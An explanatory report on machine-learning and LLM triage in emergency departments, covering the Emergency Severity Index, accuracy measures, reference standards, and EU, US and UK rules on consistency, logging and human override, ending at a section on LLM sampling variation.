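# Machine-learning triage in emergency medicine: testing consistency, audit trails and human override

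## What triage systems decide and what makes them safe

Triage is the sorting of patients by how urgently they need care. In an emergency department, a nurse usually does this within minutes of a patient's arrival and records a triage level, an urgency category that determines who sees a doctor first when patients outnumber staff and beds. Hospitals now support this judgement with machine learning, software that derives its rules from large numbers of past cases. Some of these systems recommend a triage level to the nurse, while others direct patients to a bed, a treatment area or an ambulance. Judging whether such a system is safe first requires knowing what it decides and what standard defines a correct decision.

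### From arrival to a triage level

The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) reports that 94% of emergency departments in the United States use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), a five-level scale. Two emergency physicians, Richard Wuerz and David Eitel, developed the ESI in 1998, and the handbook sets out the current version, the fifth. A nurse assigns a level by answering four questions in a fixed order.

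An invented patient, a 62-year-old man, walks in feeling weak and light-headed. He takes a sulfonylurea, a diabetes drug that can push blood sugar too low. The nurse first asks whether he needs an immediate lifesaving intervention, such as help with breathing, which would make him level 1, the most urgent. He is alert, and a finger-prick test puts his blood sugar at the low end of normal, so she moves on. He would be level 2 if he were at high risk of deteriorating, newly confused, or in severe pain or distress, but she judges that he is not. She then estimates how many types of resource he will need before a doctor can admit or discharge him. Laboratory tests count as one resource however many the laboratory runs, an electrocardiogram (ECG) counts as another, and tablets and finger-prick tests count as none. Patients who need no resources go to level 5, those who need one to level 4, and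 those who need two or more to level 3. He needs blood tests and an ECG, so he is level 3. Finally, the nurse checks his vital signs. She must reconsider the level if an adult has a heart rate above 100, a respiratory rate above 20 or an oxygen saturation below 92%. His heart rate is 104, so she reconsiders, but she leaves him at level 3.

Much of triage depends on judgement. The algorithm sets the order of the questions and the limits for vital signs, but the nurse decides what counts as high risk. The Emergency Nurses Association cites research that found nurses were accurate in that decision about 43% of the time.

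Other countries use comparable five-level scales, including the Manchester Triage System, the Australasian Triage Scale, the Canadian Triage and Acuity Scale and its Korean counterpart. Unlike the ESI, these set a target waiting time for each level. A 2025 review, *Adult Triage in the Emergency Department*, found no clear advantage of one scale over another and reported accuracy between 56% and 87%.

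### What a wrong level costs

Under-triage, which means assigning a patient a less urgent level than their condition warrants, delays care. In *Association Between Emergency Department Undertriage or Overtriage With Timeliness of Care*, Sax, Warton and colleagues (2026) examined 5.3 million adult visits to 21 emergency departments of Kaiser Permanente, a health system in northern California. Under-triaged high-acuity patients waited 8 minutes longer for care than high-acuity patients whom nurses had triaged correctly. Low-acuity patients who were over-triaged, or given too urgent a level, also waited 3 minutes longer than correctly triaged low-acuity patients and spent 42 minutes longer in the department.

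These averages are small, but they pool very different conditions. *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of 5,929 patients, found that under-triaged patients with bleeding around the brain waited 118 minutes for an order for blood-pressure medication, against 85 minutes for correctly triaged ones. Under-triaged patients with a tear in the aorta, the body's main artery, waited 9 minutes longer for a scan order and 64 minutes longer for transfer or admission. Some of that delay may come from the illness rather than the triage level, since symptoms that mislead the triage nurse may also mislead the doctor. In one common type of heart attack, under-triage made almost no difference. Nurses in all 21 departments run a rapid ECG under a standing protocol, and Sax and colleagues think this probably overrides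 the triage level. If so, a fixed rule can protect a patient when the triage nurse's judgement is wrong.

Over-triage also harms people other than the patient. An interviewee in the trade-press article *Ongoing Education, Outcomes-Focused Reviews Remain Key to Lasting Gains in Triage Accuracy* explains that when low-acuity patients enter the main treatment stream, sicker patients wait longer for a room.

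### Four kinds of system

**Risk models that advise nurses** estimate probabilities from structured data. The system in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, a 2026 economic evaluation, uses age, sex, mode of arrival, vital signs, chief complaint and active medical problems to estimate the probabilities of critical care (death in hospital or admission to intensive care), emergency surgery, and admission to hospital. If either of the first two probabilities passes a threshold, the system recommends level 1 or 2. Otherwise, it uses the probability of admission to choose among levels 3 to 5. The nurse sees the recommendation within seconds, with a plain-language explanation, and can choose another level.

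**Large language models (LLMs)** take in text, so they can use material that a risk model has no field for, such as a nurse's free-text note, but they may answer the same question differently on a second run. In *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?*, Aygun, Imdat and Dalgic (2026) gave ChatGPT 4o and Grok 3 a short description of each of 1,505 children, with complaint, chronic diseases and vital signs, and asked for an ESI level, which each model returned as a single number. *AI-enabled decision support systems for patient triage*, a review of 40 studies by Hong, Crowder and colleagues, found that generative models tend to over-triage.

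**Tools that question patients directly** use the answers to advise them on whether and how soon to seek care, usually before any clinician has seen them. In *Triage Accuracy and the Safety of User-Initiated Symptom Assessment* (2024), the Finnish symptom checker Omaolo matched a nurse's assessment in 53.7% of 877 cases. There were 22 cases of under-triage for every 100 suitable assessments, yet the researchers classed 97.6% of all assessments as safe, so a buyer needs to know how they defined "safe". These tools also overlap with the previous kind. *Evaluating large language model workflows in clinical decision support* (2025) tested LLMs both for members of the public who enter only symptoms and for clinicians who add clinical data.

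**Systems that allocate beds or ambulances** assign a place or a priority, or forecast demand. Some use the same triage data as risk models. *Machine learning to predict hospital admission at triage in paediatric emergency care*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found that models predicting admission rank a child who will be admitted above one who will not about 84% of the time, which is useful for planning beds. Shryock (2026), in *A simple triage fix cuts emergency department wait times by 11 minutes*, describes a data-driven protocol that decides where in the department patients receive care. Ambulance dispatch systems assign a priority code based on a telephone call. A wrong allocation can harm a patient whose own data the system handled correctly, because the bed went to someone else.

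### Consistency, auditability and override

A system is consistent if it gives the same patient the same level whenever the relevant facts are the same. Without consistency, a nurse whose screen times out can re-enter an unchanged case of chest pain and receive level 3 where she had received level 2 a minute earlier. How long the patient waits then depends on which answer she happened to see. (This failure and the two that follow are illustrations, not reported incidents.)

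Auditability means that someone can later reconstruct a single decision, from the input data to the action staff took. If a patient collapses in the waiting room and the record holds only "level 3", nobody can tell whether the system recommended level 3, or recommended level 2 and a nurse downgraded the patient because the department was full. The Emergency Nurses Association says that pressure on triage nurses to downgrade patients because of crowding is dangerous but not uncommon, and asks nurses to document every change of level and the reason for it.

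An override is a clinician's decision to assign a triage level, or take an action, other than the one the system recommended. If overriding is difficult or impossible, a man who is grey and sweating but has tolerable vital signs waits at level 4, because the software has no input for his appearance, which an experienced nurse would notice at a glance.

High average accuracy does not guarantee any of these properties. Suppose a system assesses the same 100 patients twice and is right about 80 of them each time. If its 20 errors fall on different patients in each run, 40 people receive a different level the second time, although accuracy stays at 80%. A system can also be right nine times in ten and keep no records. An accuracy score for the system alone does not show whether nurses catch its errors or abandon their own correct judgements.

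### Sensitivity, specificity and weighted kappa

Accuracy also does not show which errors a system makes. Three other measures do, as an example with ten invented patients illustrates. Two of the patients belong at level 2, five at level 3 and three at level 4. A system assigns seven of them correctly. It places one level 2 patient at level 3, one level 3 patient at level 2, and one level 4 patient at level 3.

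Sensitivity is the share of urgent patients whom the system classifies as urgent. If levels 1 and 2 count as urgent, it identified one of two urgent patients, or 50%. Specificity is the share of non-urgent patients whom it classifies as non-urgent, which was seven of eight, or 87.5%.

Weighted kappa measures agreement beyond chance and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. In its usual form for triage it squares the distance between the two levels, so that an error of two levels counts four times as much as an error of one:

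weighted kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

The three errors of one level add up to an observed disagreement of 3. Chance alone, with the same numbers of patients at each level, would produce 9, so kappa is 1 − 3/9 = 0.67. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the system instead placed the missed level 2 patient at level 4, accuracy would still be 70% and sensitivity 50%, but kappa would fall to 0.39.

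A program that assigned level 3 to all ten would be within one level of the truth every time, with a kappa of 0. Real data can produce a similar result. In *Interpretable Machine Learning for Emergency Department Triage*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained risk models on 133,198 Korean visits. Their best model came within one level in 94.7% of cases, with a weighted kappa of 0.476. But levels 2 to 4 held 89.5% of the patients, so assigning level 3 to everyone would have come within one level in 89.5% of cases.

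Kappa has its own weakness because it depends on the mix of patients. In *A multi-national observational study on the concordance between the translational triage tool and routine triage*, the Polish sample reached a perfect kappa of 1.00, but it contained only two categories. Kappa values from different test sets are therefore a poor basis for ranking systems.

### Right according to whom

Each of these measures needs a reference standard, which is the judgement or outcome used to determine whether a decision was right or wrong. Wandl, Kellerer and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic test accuracy of the Emergency Severity Index*, note that there is no generally accepted reference standard for urgency. Researchers use three different standards.

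The easiest label to obtain is the triage level that the nurse recorded, which exists for nearly every past visit. Song and colleagues used the level that a triage nurse or emergency physician had assigned. A model trained on such labels also learns the mistakes in them. If nurses under-triage some group of patients, a model that does the same is scored as accurate.

Expert judgement is meant to correct for that. Aygun and colleagues had paediatric specialists reassess each child without seeing the nurse's level. But the specialists had examined the children, while the LLMs had only a few lines of text. The researchers also did not measure how far the specialists agreed with one another. A consensus of several experts is more reliable, but it takes time, so it tends to cover few cases.

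Treatment changes later outcomes, such as death or admission to intensive care, so they are a misleading guide to urgency even though they look more objective. A patient with a severe allergic reaction needs adrenaline at once and is rightly level 1, yet may go home the same day. Treatment records can also mislead. In their 2025 study, Sax and colleagues checked charts by hand and agreed with fewer than half of the over-triage labels that their outcome-based algorithm had assigned. Many of the disputed cases were heart-attack patients who had rightly received level 1 but passed through the department so fast that they received no critical treatment there.

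The case of the man with diabetes shows how far the standards can diverge. Suppose his blood sugar drops two hours after he arrives, a doctor gives him concentrated dextrose into a vein, and he recovers and goes home. Suppose also that an expert panel decides his drug put him at high risk from the start.

| Reference standard | If a system had recommended level 3 | If it had recommended level 2 |
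|---|---|---|
| Nurse's recorded level (3) | Right | Over-triage |
| Expert consensus (2) | Under-triage | Right |
| Death or intensive care (neither occurred) | Right | False alarm |
| Critical treatment given (dextrose) | Under-triage | Right |

The last two rows are outcome standards that contradict each other. The rule in the bottom row comes from *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023), which found that concentrated dextrose was the most common critical drug in cases under-triaged at level 3.

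### How well nurses do without help

A new system competes with triage that already misses some critically ill patients. Wandl and colleagues pooled 27 studies with 510,777 patients and found that the Emergency Severity Index (ESI) had a sensitivity of about 82%, whether the outcome was death or intensive care, so nurses using it miss roughly one critically ill patient in five. Single studies ranged from 46% to 100%. *Age Differences in the Discrimination and Level‐Specific Risk of Emergency Severity Index* (Nguyen, 2026) found that at one American centre the index separated critical from other patients less well at 80 and over than at 18 to 64.

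Nurse triage can score worse when it is measured against expert judgement. In a study by Aygun and colleagues, nurses agreed with the specialist on 53.1% of children, with a kappa of 0.42, and recognised 48 of 129 critical cases. ChatGPT 4o agreed with the specialist on 76.1%. The study covered one hospital for one month and did not include ambulance arrivals. The researchers ran each case through ChatGPT 4o only once, so the result does not measure its consistency.

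Agreement between nurses varies just as widely. In *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Emergency Triage Using Synthetic Clinical Dialogues* (2026), two experienced nurses reached weighted kappas of 0.833 and 0.838 against the reference levels on 50 written cases, and GPT-5.2 reached 0.902. *An inter-rater reliability study of a modified version of SATS* (2026) tested a four-level scale for use before hospital, and its raters collectively used all four levels for nine of the 30 written cases. Overall agreement was 0.602 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that can handle many raters. Written cases with clear answers raise everyone's scores, so a hospital needs the agreement figure for its own nurses and patients before it can call a system an improvement.

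Much of the current interest in machine-learning triage goes back to the 2023 Kaiser study. Sax and colleagues applied their treatment-based rules to 5.3 million adult visits between 2016 and 2020 and estimated that nurses had mistriaged 32.2% of them, 28.9% too urgently and 3.3% not urgently enough. Under-triage was much more common among patients who needed a critical intervention. Sensitivity for them was 65.9%, so about a third had received level 3, 4 or 5. Nurses had put 61.4% of all patients at level 3, where the scale separates them least. Black patients had an 18.5% higher relative risk of under-triage than White patients, and a model trained on nurses' levels would reproduce this kind of error.

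The study covered version 4 of the ESI, and it cautions against applying its figures to version 5, which appeared in 2023. The sensitivity it reports is lower than the pooled 82% at least partly because it counted treatments such as dextrose as well as death and intensive care. *Emergency Severity Index Version 4 and Triage of Pediatric Emergency Department Patients* (2024), by the same group, found that nurses had triaged only 34.1% of children's visits correctly and over-triaged 58.5%, as MDedge reported. Kaiser researchers have also been developing a machine-learning triage tool. AHRQ's *Machine Learning to Improve Patient Triage in the Emergency Department*, a project page from the US federal agency for healthcare research, describes models built on more than six million visits, which are to show nurses in all 21 departments each patient's risk of critical illness and admission.

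## Establishing which rules apply and what they require

The law classifies triage systems mainly by what their makers intend them to do. If a vendor sells the same risk model both to recommend triage levels and to forecast how many beds a hospital will need overnight, the two products may fall into different legal categories. Anyone assessing a system therefore starts with the vendor's statement of its intended use and compares it with everything else the vendor has written about the product.

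In the European Union that comparison has legal force. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, defines a system's intended purpose by its instructions, sales material, public statements and technical documentation. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a disclaimer in the terms of service does not help a vendor whose examples or marketing promote the excluded use. On this reading, an LLM vendor could not rely on a contract that rules out clinical use if its website shows a nurse sorting patients with the product.

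A hospital can also change a system's purpose. If its informatics team writes prompts that make a general-purpose LLM assign triage levels, the hospital becomes the "provider" of a high-risk system, the Act's term for whoever develops a system or puts it on the market, and takes on the maker's duties. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, then requires the original supplier to share its documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give technical access for testing. The supplier is exempt if it has clearly specified that its product must not be turned into a high-risk system. The hospital should look for such a clause before it builds anything, because it may be unable to meet its new duties without the supplier's help.

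### Two European routes to high-risk status

The Act places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. A triage system can qualify as high-risk under Annex III, which lists sensitive uses, or under medical device law.

Point 5(d) of Annex III covers systems that evaluate emergency calls, or that dispatch emergency services or set priorities for dispatching them, "as well as of emergency healthcare patient triage systems". Read literally, the last phrase refers to dispatching triage systems, which makes no sense in a hospital. The European Commission keeps the odd wording in its draft but makes clear, through an example, that software that prioritises patients in an emergency department is high-risk.

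| What the system does | Classification in the Commission's draft |
|---|---|
| Prioritises emergency department patients without clinical assessment or diagnosis | High-risk |
| Listens to emergency calls and helps the call-taker classify their severity | High-risk |
| Assesses the urgency of messages to a mental health crisis service, without diagnosis | High-risk |
| Shows rescuers where casualties are and their body temperature, without ranking them | Within point 5(d), but exempt |
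| Transcribes emergency calls and picks out keywords | Outside point 5(d) |
| Estimates healing time for bed management | Outside point 5(d) |

The first row covers only programs that work "without clinical assessment or diagnosis". A program that orders the waiting room by arrival time and the triage level a nurse has already assigned fits that description. A program that works out the level from the patient's complaint and vital signs probably falls outside it, because that is a clinical assessment, and so follows the medical-device route.

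Under the EU's Medical Devices Regulation, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, which includes the diagnosis, prediction or prognosis of disease. A risk model that estimates a patient's chance of dying or needing intensive care is hard to exclude from that definition. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in health, and class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. An independent organisation called a notified body must assess software in class IIa or above before sale, and this requirement makes the software high-risk under the AI Act.

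The European Commission still treats triage software as high-risk under point 5(d) if it does not meet the conditions of the device route. The route affects who checks the system. A provider under point 5(d) assesses its own compliance, whereas a notified body examines a class IIa device and must include the AI Act's requirements in its assessment. The European Union has now specified that the provider follows the device procedure if a system falls under both routes.

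Systems that allocate beds are harder to classify. Software that only forecasts bed demand resembles the healing-time example and would fall outside point 5(d). But many products combine functions, and one estimate of a patient's probability of admission could serve both bed planning and triage. The Commission treats components as a single system if their joint output materially influences a decision about an individual. The law firm Osborne Clarke concludes from this in *Life Sciences and Healthcare* that one module with an Annex III use makes the entire system high-risk. A vendor therefore cannot avoid the high-risk category by selling a triage product's scoring engine and queue display separately.

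The July amendments also narrowed the term "safety component", which matters when AI software is part of a larger medical device. A component that only improves service efficiency or convenience no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health. A module that assigns monitored beds could be classed either way. If its failure would leave a patient with an unstable heart rhythm in an unmonitored corridor, it should count as a safety component even if it is labelled an efficiency tool.

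### Why a nurse's approval does not change the category

The European Commission rejects the argument that triage software belongs in a lower risk category because a nurse makes the final decision, though vendors often describe their software as support for that reason. Classification depends on the software's intended purpose, which doesn't change when a person approves each recommendation. Human oversight is one of the duties that high-risk status imposes, so it would be circular to let a provider avoid that status by promising oversight.

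A provider may still claim an exemption under Article 6(3), which covers Annex III systems that do not materially influence a decision. There are four grounds, and the Commission reads all of them narrowly:

- **A narrow procedural task**, such as sorting documents into fixed folders. Attaching a score or a ranking goes beyond this, and a triage level is a ranking.
- **Improving the result of a completed human activity.** A tool that reads the nurse's recorded level and proposes a different one would not qualify, because the Commission excludes tools that offer a substantially different result.
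- **Detecting patterns in past decisions.** A program that reviews last month's triage levels for quality assurance could qualify if it proposes nothing for live patients.
- **A preparatory task.** General background information qualifies. A specific recommendation on an individual case does not, because the Commission considers that it plays a decisive role.

Even a system that meets one of these conditions loses the exemption if it profiles people, that is, if it automatically processes personal data to evaluate personal aspects such as health. Software that recommends triage levels does this for every patient. The retrospective review tool could also lose its exemption if it rated individual nurses. The exemption does not cover systems that are high-risk through the device route.

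These readings are not yet settled. The Commission published the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026. It later extended the consultation deadline from 23 June to 23 July, according to Mondaq's *Who Bears Responsibility For AI In Arbitration?*. The Commission's publication page presents the guidelines as a draft, and there is no formal timetable for adopting them, according to *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The draft is still the best available evidence of how regulators will approach a triage product, and a vendor that disagrees with it should be able to explain why in writing.

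### When the duties begin

The amended Act applies its high-risk rules from 2 December 2027 to systems classified under Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to those classified through the device route. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. The European Union attributes the delay to the late preparation of technical standards and national supervision.

It is less clear which date governs a triage product that falls under both routes. The Commission's draft applies Annex III only when the device route does not apply, which points to August 2028. But under the amended Act, a system can belong to both groups, and the Act specifies only which assessment procedure such a system follows, not which date applies. A hospital can avoid the question by planning for December 2027.

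Medical-device law already applies, and neither date postpones it. A vendor that tells a hospital in 2026 that its triage software "does not need approval until 2028" may be right about the AI Act. But if the software is a medical device, it still needs a CE mark, the sign that it conforms to EU rules, before anyone uses it on patients.

The high-risk rules apply to a system placed on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If a private hospital starts using an Annex III system in October 2027 and the vendor leaves the design alone, the duties described below would not apply. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. (The Commission's May draft still gives 2 August 2026 as the cut-off for older systems, but the July regulation replaced that date.) A vendor that retrains or replaces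 its model may lose this exemption, so the contract should state in advance how the vendor will make updates.

### What the AI Act demands of the system

The July regulation did not amend the articles on risk management, logging, human oversight, or accuracy and robustness. Those articles contain many requirements for process but almost none for acceptable results.

Article 9 requires **risk management** throughout the system's life. The provider must identify known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them for both normal use and foreseeable misuse, take measures against them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. In triage, foreseeable misuse would include a rushed nurse entering "unwell" as the complaint and skipping the respiratory rate. The provider must also test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined beforehand,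 so setting the limit for missed level 2 patients after seeing the results does not meet the requirement. The Act does not set the thresholds, but a buyer can ask which ones the provider chose, when it chose them, and what the test results were.

Accuracy and robustness fall under Article 15. A high-risk system must reach an "appropriate" level of both and perform consistently in those respects throughout its life, and the provider must declare the accuracy figures in the instructions for use. The consistency requirement covers the level of accuracy, so a system could meet it even if its errors fell on different patients in each run. A stricter reading is possible, because the article also requires resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system, and a triage level that changes when nothing about the patient has changed looks like an inconsistency. No court has had to choose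 between these readings for a triage system, since the article does not apply yet.

Medical-device law is more direct. The Medical Devices Regulation requires makers to design software to ensure repeatability, reliability and performance in line with its intended use. A hospital that wants to know how often a product changes its answer can therefore ask for the repeatability evidence in the device's technical file. The regulation sets no limit on variation either, and the maker can argue that some variation is in line with the intended use.

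Article 12 on **logging** requires the system to be technically able to record events automatically. The logs must help identify situations in which the system presents a risk, support monitoring after sale, and allow the hospital to monitor the system's operation. The Act sets minimum log contents, such as the time of each use and the people who verified the result, only for remote biometric identification systems. A provider of a triage system could therefore record every recommendation, leave out the level the nurse finally assigned, and still argue that it had complied, although nobody could then reconstruct the decision.

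Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs under its control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26 puts the same duty on the hospital for logs it controls. Six months is short for medicine. A family may need longer than that to learn that a triage decision went wrong, and German law requires doctors to keep a patient's record for ten years after treatment ends. If the vendor hosts the software, it will hold most of the logs, and the hospital will need a contractual right to obtain them.

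Article 14 requires the provider to design the system for **human oversight**. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions), interpret its output correctly, and stop it. They must also be able to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. This gives override a firm legal basis in the EU, but the article does not specify how many clicks an override may take, whether the triage nurse must give a reason, or how to check whether nurses override at the right moments.

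Harmonised standards were supposed to supply some of the missing detail. A provider that follows such a standard is legally presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. *AI Act*, a timeline updated in October 2026 (European Parliament Research, 2025), reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and that one standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026 while the rest remained in development. That standard covers how a company organises its work, so a hospital cannot use it to determine how often a triage system may give inconsistent results.

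Device makers' duties may still change before 2028. The July regulation lets the Commission limit individual AI Act requirements where a product law already gives equivalent protection, and it requires the Commission to publish guidance by 1 August 2027 on how the two sets of rules fit together.

### What it demands of the hospital

A hospital that uses a triage system is a "deployer", and Article 26 gives it duties that it cannot pass to the vendor by contract. It must follow the system's instructions for use, which matters if an adult department starts using it to triage children. It must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Authority is the most demanding of these requirements. A competent, well-trained nurse may still lack it if they need a doctor's permission to depart from the recommended level.

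The hospital must also ensure that the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose, monitor the system in operation, and suspend its use if there is reason to think the system presents a risk. After a serious incident, the hospital must inform the provider immediately, and then the authorities. Before introducing the system at a workplace, it must inform staff and their representatives.

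The Act also requires deployers to tell people when an Annex III system makes or helps make decisions about them, and it lets anyone whom such a decision significantly harms ask for a clear explanation of the system's role. An emergency department will need a way to tell frightened patients this without slowing triage. To answer a request for an explanation, it will need a record of what the system recommended and what the nurse then did, so the right to an explanation requires the hospital to record more than the article on logging does.

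Public hospitals, and private ones that provide public services, must also assess how an Annex III system could affect fundamental rights before they first use it. They must describe how and how often they will use it, which groups it may affect, what harm it could do, and how people will oversee it. A hospital can use this assessment to examine whether a triage system under-triages some groups more than others, as the Kaiser nurses did with Black patients. The European Union now allows hospitals to refer to their data-protection assessment where the two overlap, and has asked its AI Office for a template.

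A deployer that breaches its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. For a large organisation, the limit is the higher of the two. Each member state decides how far it fines public bodies.

### The American exemption for decision support

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act's high-risk category. The federal question is whether a triage system is a medical device, which would bring it under the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In 2016, Congress excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), final guidance issued in January, explains how the agency understands that exclusion, which is in section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A software function must meet all four criteria to qualify:

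1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from an in vitro diagnostic device, or a pattern or signal from a signal acquisition system.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease or condition.
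4. It enables the professional to review the basis of the recommendations independently, so that he or she does not rely primarily on them in deciding about an individual patient.

The January edition replaced the one from September 2022 and is less strict in places. In 2022 the FDA treated support for time-critical decisions as a reason for failing criterion 3, and the new edition drops this. But the FDA still counts time-critical use against the exemption under criterion 4, reasoning that a professional who has to act at once is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation. A triage product that benefits from the change to criterion 3 can therefore still fail criterion 4 because its use is time-critical. Emergency departments could easily miss this because commentators stressed the looser criterion 3.

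### A triage recommendation, criterion by criterion

A system could advise the nurse about the 62-year-old man with diabetes from the earlier example. It would read his age, complaint, drug list, vital signs and blood sugar, and recommend level 2.

Whether a system meets criterion 1 depends on the type of data it uses. The FDA has treated single measurements as medical information, and repeated or continuous ones as a pattern or signal. One heart rate of 104 and one blood sugar value entered by the nurse are probably acceptable. A system that reads the trace from a heart monitor or interprets the ECG fails the criterion and is a device, whatever its other features.

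Criterion 2 causes little difficulty. Vital signs, complaints and drug lists are the kind of information that clinicians routinely exchange about a patient.

Criterion 3 requires that the recommendation go to a health professional. A registered nurse qualifies but a patient at home does not, so a symptom checker for the public cannot use this exemption. It is less clear that a triage level is the right kind of recommendation, because it expresses urgency, and a vendor has to argue that advice on urgency is advice about diagnosis or treatment. The system also gives one answer instead of a list of options. The 2022 edition was strict about single, specific outputs. In the 2026 edition, the FDA intends not to enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate, if the software meets the other criteria. It is doubtful that level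 2 is the only appropriate answer for this man, since his nurse chose level 3 and an expert panel might choose level 2.

The exemption will usually fail on criterion 4. The vendor can display the reasons for the recommendation: the patient takes a sulfonylurea, his blood sugar is at the low end of normal, and his heart rate is raised. It can also describe the data behind the model and say which information is missing. But the nurse has only a few minutes with him while others wait, and level 2 is meant to identify people who should not wait. The 2022 edition gave the example of software that analyses a patient's data to detect a life-threatening condition such as stroke or sepsis and alerts a clinician. The FDA considered that software a device, and a recommendation of level 1 or 2 does much the same thing.

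For general emergency triage, the safer assumption is that the software is a device. Most arrivals are not emergencies, and a nurse has ample time to consider whether a sprained ankle belongs at level 4 or 5. But the same software function also handles patients with failing hearts, and its maker cannot know beforehand which patients will arrive. A vendor would have a better case that its system is not a device if the system were restricted to patients whom a nurse has already placed at level 3 or below.

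In 2024 the FDA authorised one program of this kind, the Sepsis ImmunoScore, as a medical device. It estimates the risk of sepsis from data in the patient's record. It is unclear from primary sources whether the FDA has cleared either TriageGO or KATE, two commercial triage systems in American emergency departments, or whether their makers rely on the exemption. A hospital can ask the vendor for the FDA authorisation number, which anyone can look up in the agency's public database, or for its written analysis of the four criteria. The passage on criterion 4 in that analysis deserves the closest reading.

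The FDA also does not review exempt software before sale, so an exemption is not evidence that the software is accurate or gives the same patient the same triage level each time. For a device, the maker must show reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, and hospitals must report deaths to which the device may have contributed. Both requirements are useful, but neither produces a record of each triage decision.

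### What American vendors must disclose

A separate federal transparency rule, known as HTI-1, was issued in 2024 by the health department's office for health information technology, which certifies electronic health record systems. From 1 January 2025, it required makers of certified systems to give users access to 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool they supply. The attributes include the tool's intended use, the uses its developer warns against, the data behind it, how its developer tested it for fairness and on outside data, and the schedule for updates. The rule requires this information but sets no standard for its contents, so a developer can comply by disclosing poor performance.

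The rule has two gaps that matter for triage. First, it applies to the makers of certified record systems, and covers an independent vendor's triage product only when one of those makers supplies it as part of its own system. Second, the rule's closest equivalent to an override record is a function for exporting what the user did in response to each piece of advice, and this covers tools built on fixed clinical rules but not predictive models.

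In December 2025 the same office proposed a deregulatory rule, HTI-5, that would remove the 2024 rule's source-attribute requirements for AI tools. A buyer should check whether that proposal has become final before relying on the 2024 rule. Writing the same disclosures into the purchase contract would keep them mandatory even if the rule changes, and would also cover vendors the rule never reached.

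### The United Kingdom

In England, two clinical-safety standards apply to health software whether or not it is a medical device. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer and DCB0160 to the organisation that deploys the software. Each must appoint a registered clinician with suitable training as clinical safety officer, keep a log of hazards, and write a safety case explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable. A hospital would list "system gives a different level on re-entry" as a hazard, estimate how likely and how harmful it is, and record what it does in response. If the software is also a device, the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 apply in Great Britain, and they too require software to be repeatable and reliable for its intended use. Because these regulations derive from older European rules, some decision-support software can still enter the lowest risk class on the maker's own declaration,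 without the outside assessment that the EU now requires. A British hospital should therefore find out which class the product is in and who assessed it, since a product may carry the mark on its label when only its maker has assessed it.

### Requirements and gaps compared

| Regime | Consistency | Records | Override | Left unspecified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk system | Accuracy and robustness must hold throughout the system's life; the provider tests against thresholds it sets beforehand | Automatic logs, kept for at least six months | Overseers must be able to disregard, override or reverse the output | Minimum accuracy; how often a repeated run may change the level; contents of a triage log; how to measure override |
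| EU medical-device law | Software must be repeatable in line with its intended use | Technical file and incident reports | No separate right to override; the maker must reduce risks from errors in use | Any figure for repeatability; a record of each decision |
| US, exempt decision support | No FDA requirement | No FDA requirement | The professional must be able to review the basis of the advice | Every measure of performance |
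| US, medical device | The maker must show reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness | Complaint files and reports of deaths and serious injuries | Depends on the use the FDA authorised | A general limit on repeat variation; a record of each decision |
| US transparency rule of 2024 | Disclosure of test results | Source attributes; export of user responses for rule-based tools only | No requirement | Minimum performance; responses to predictive tools |
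| England, DCB0129 and DCB0160 | Manufacturer and hospital assess inconsistency as a hazard | Hazard log and safety case | Only where the safety case relies on it | Any numerical limit; contents of a decision log |

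## Testing whether the same patient gets the same answer

None of these regimes limits how often a triage system may change its answer about an unchanged patient, so a hospital has to measure this itself and set its own limit. The basic test is to submit the same case many times and count how often the triage level changes. The count is easy to misread because it depends on which cases the testers choose, how often they run each one and which part of the system they repeat.

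### Where the variation comes from

**Sampling** makes an LLM's answers vary by design. The model writes its answer one token, or short piece of text, at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. If "2" has a probability of 0.6 for a borderline patient and "3" has 0.4, about four runs in ten will return level 3. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the software favours the most likely token, and at zero it always picks that token. A hosted model can still vary at zero because its servers process many customers' requests together, which can cause tiny rounding differences that change the choice when two tokens are almost equally likely.

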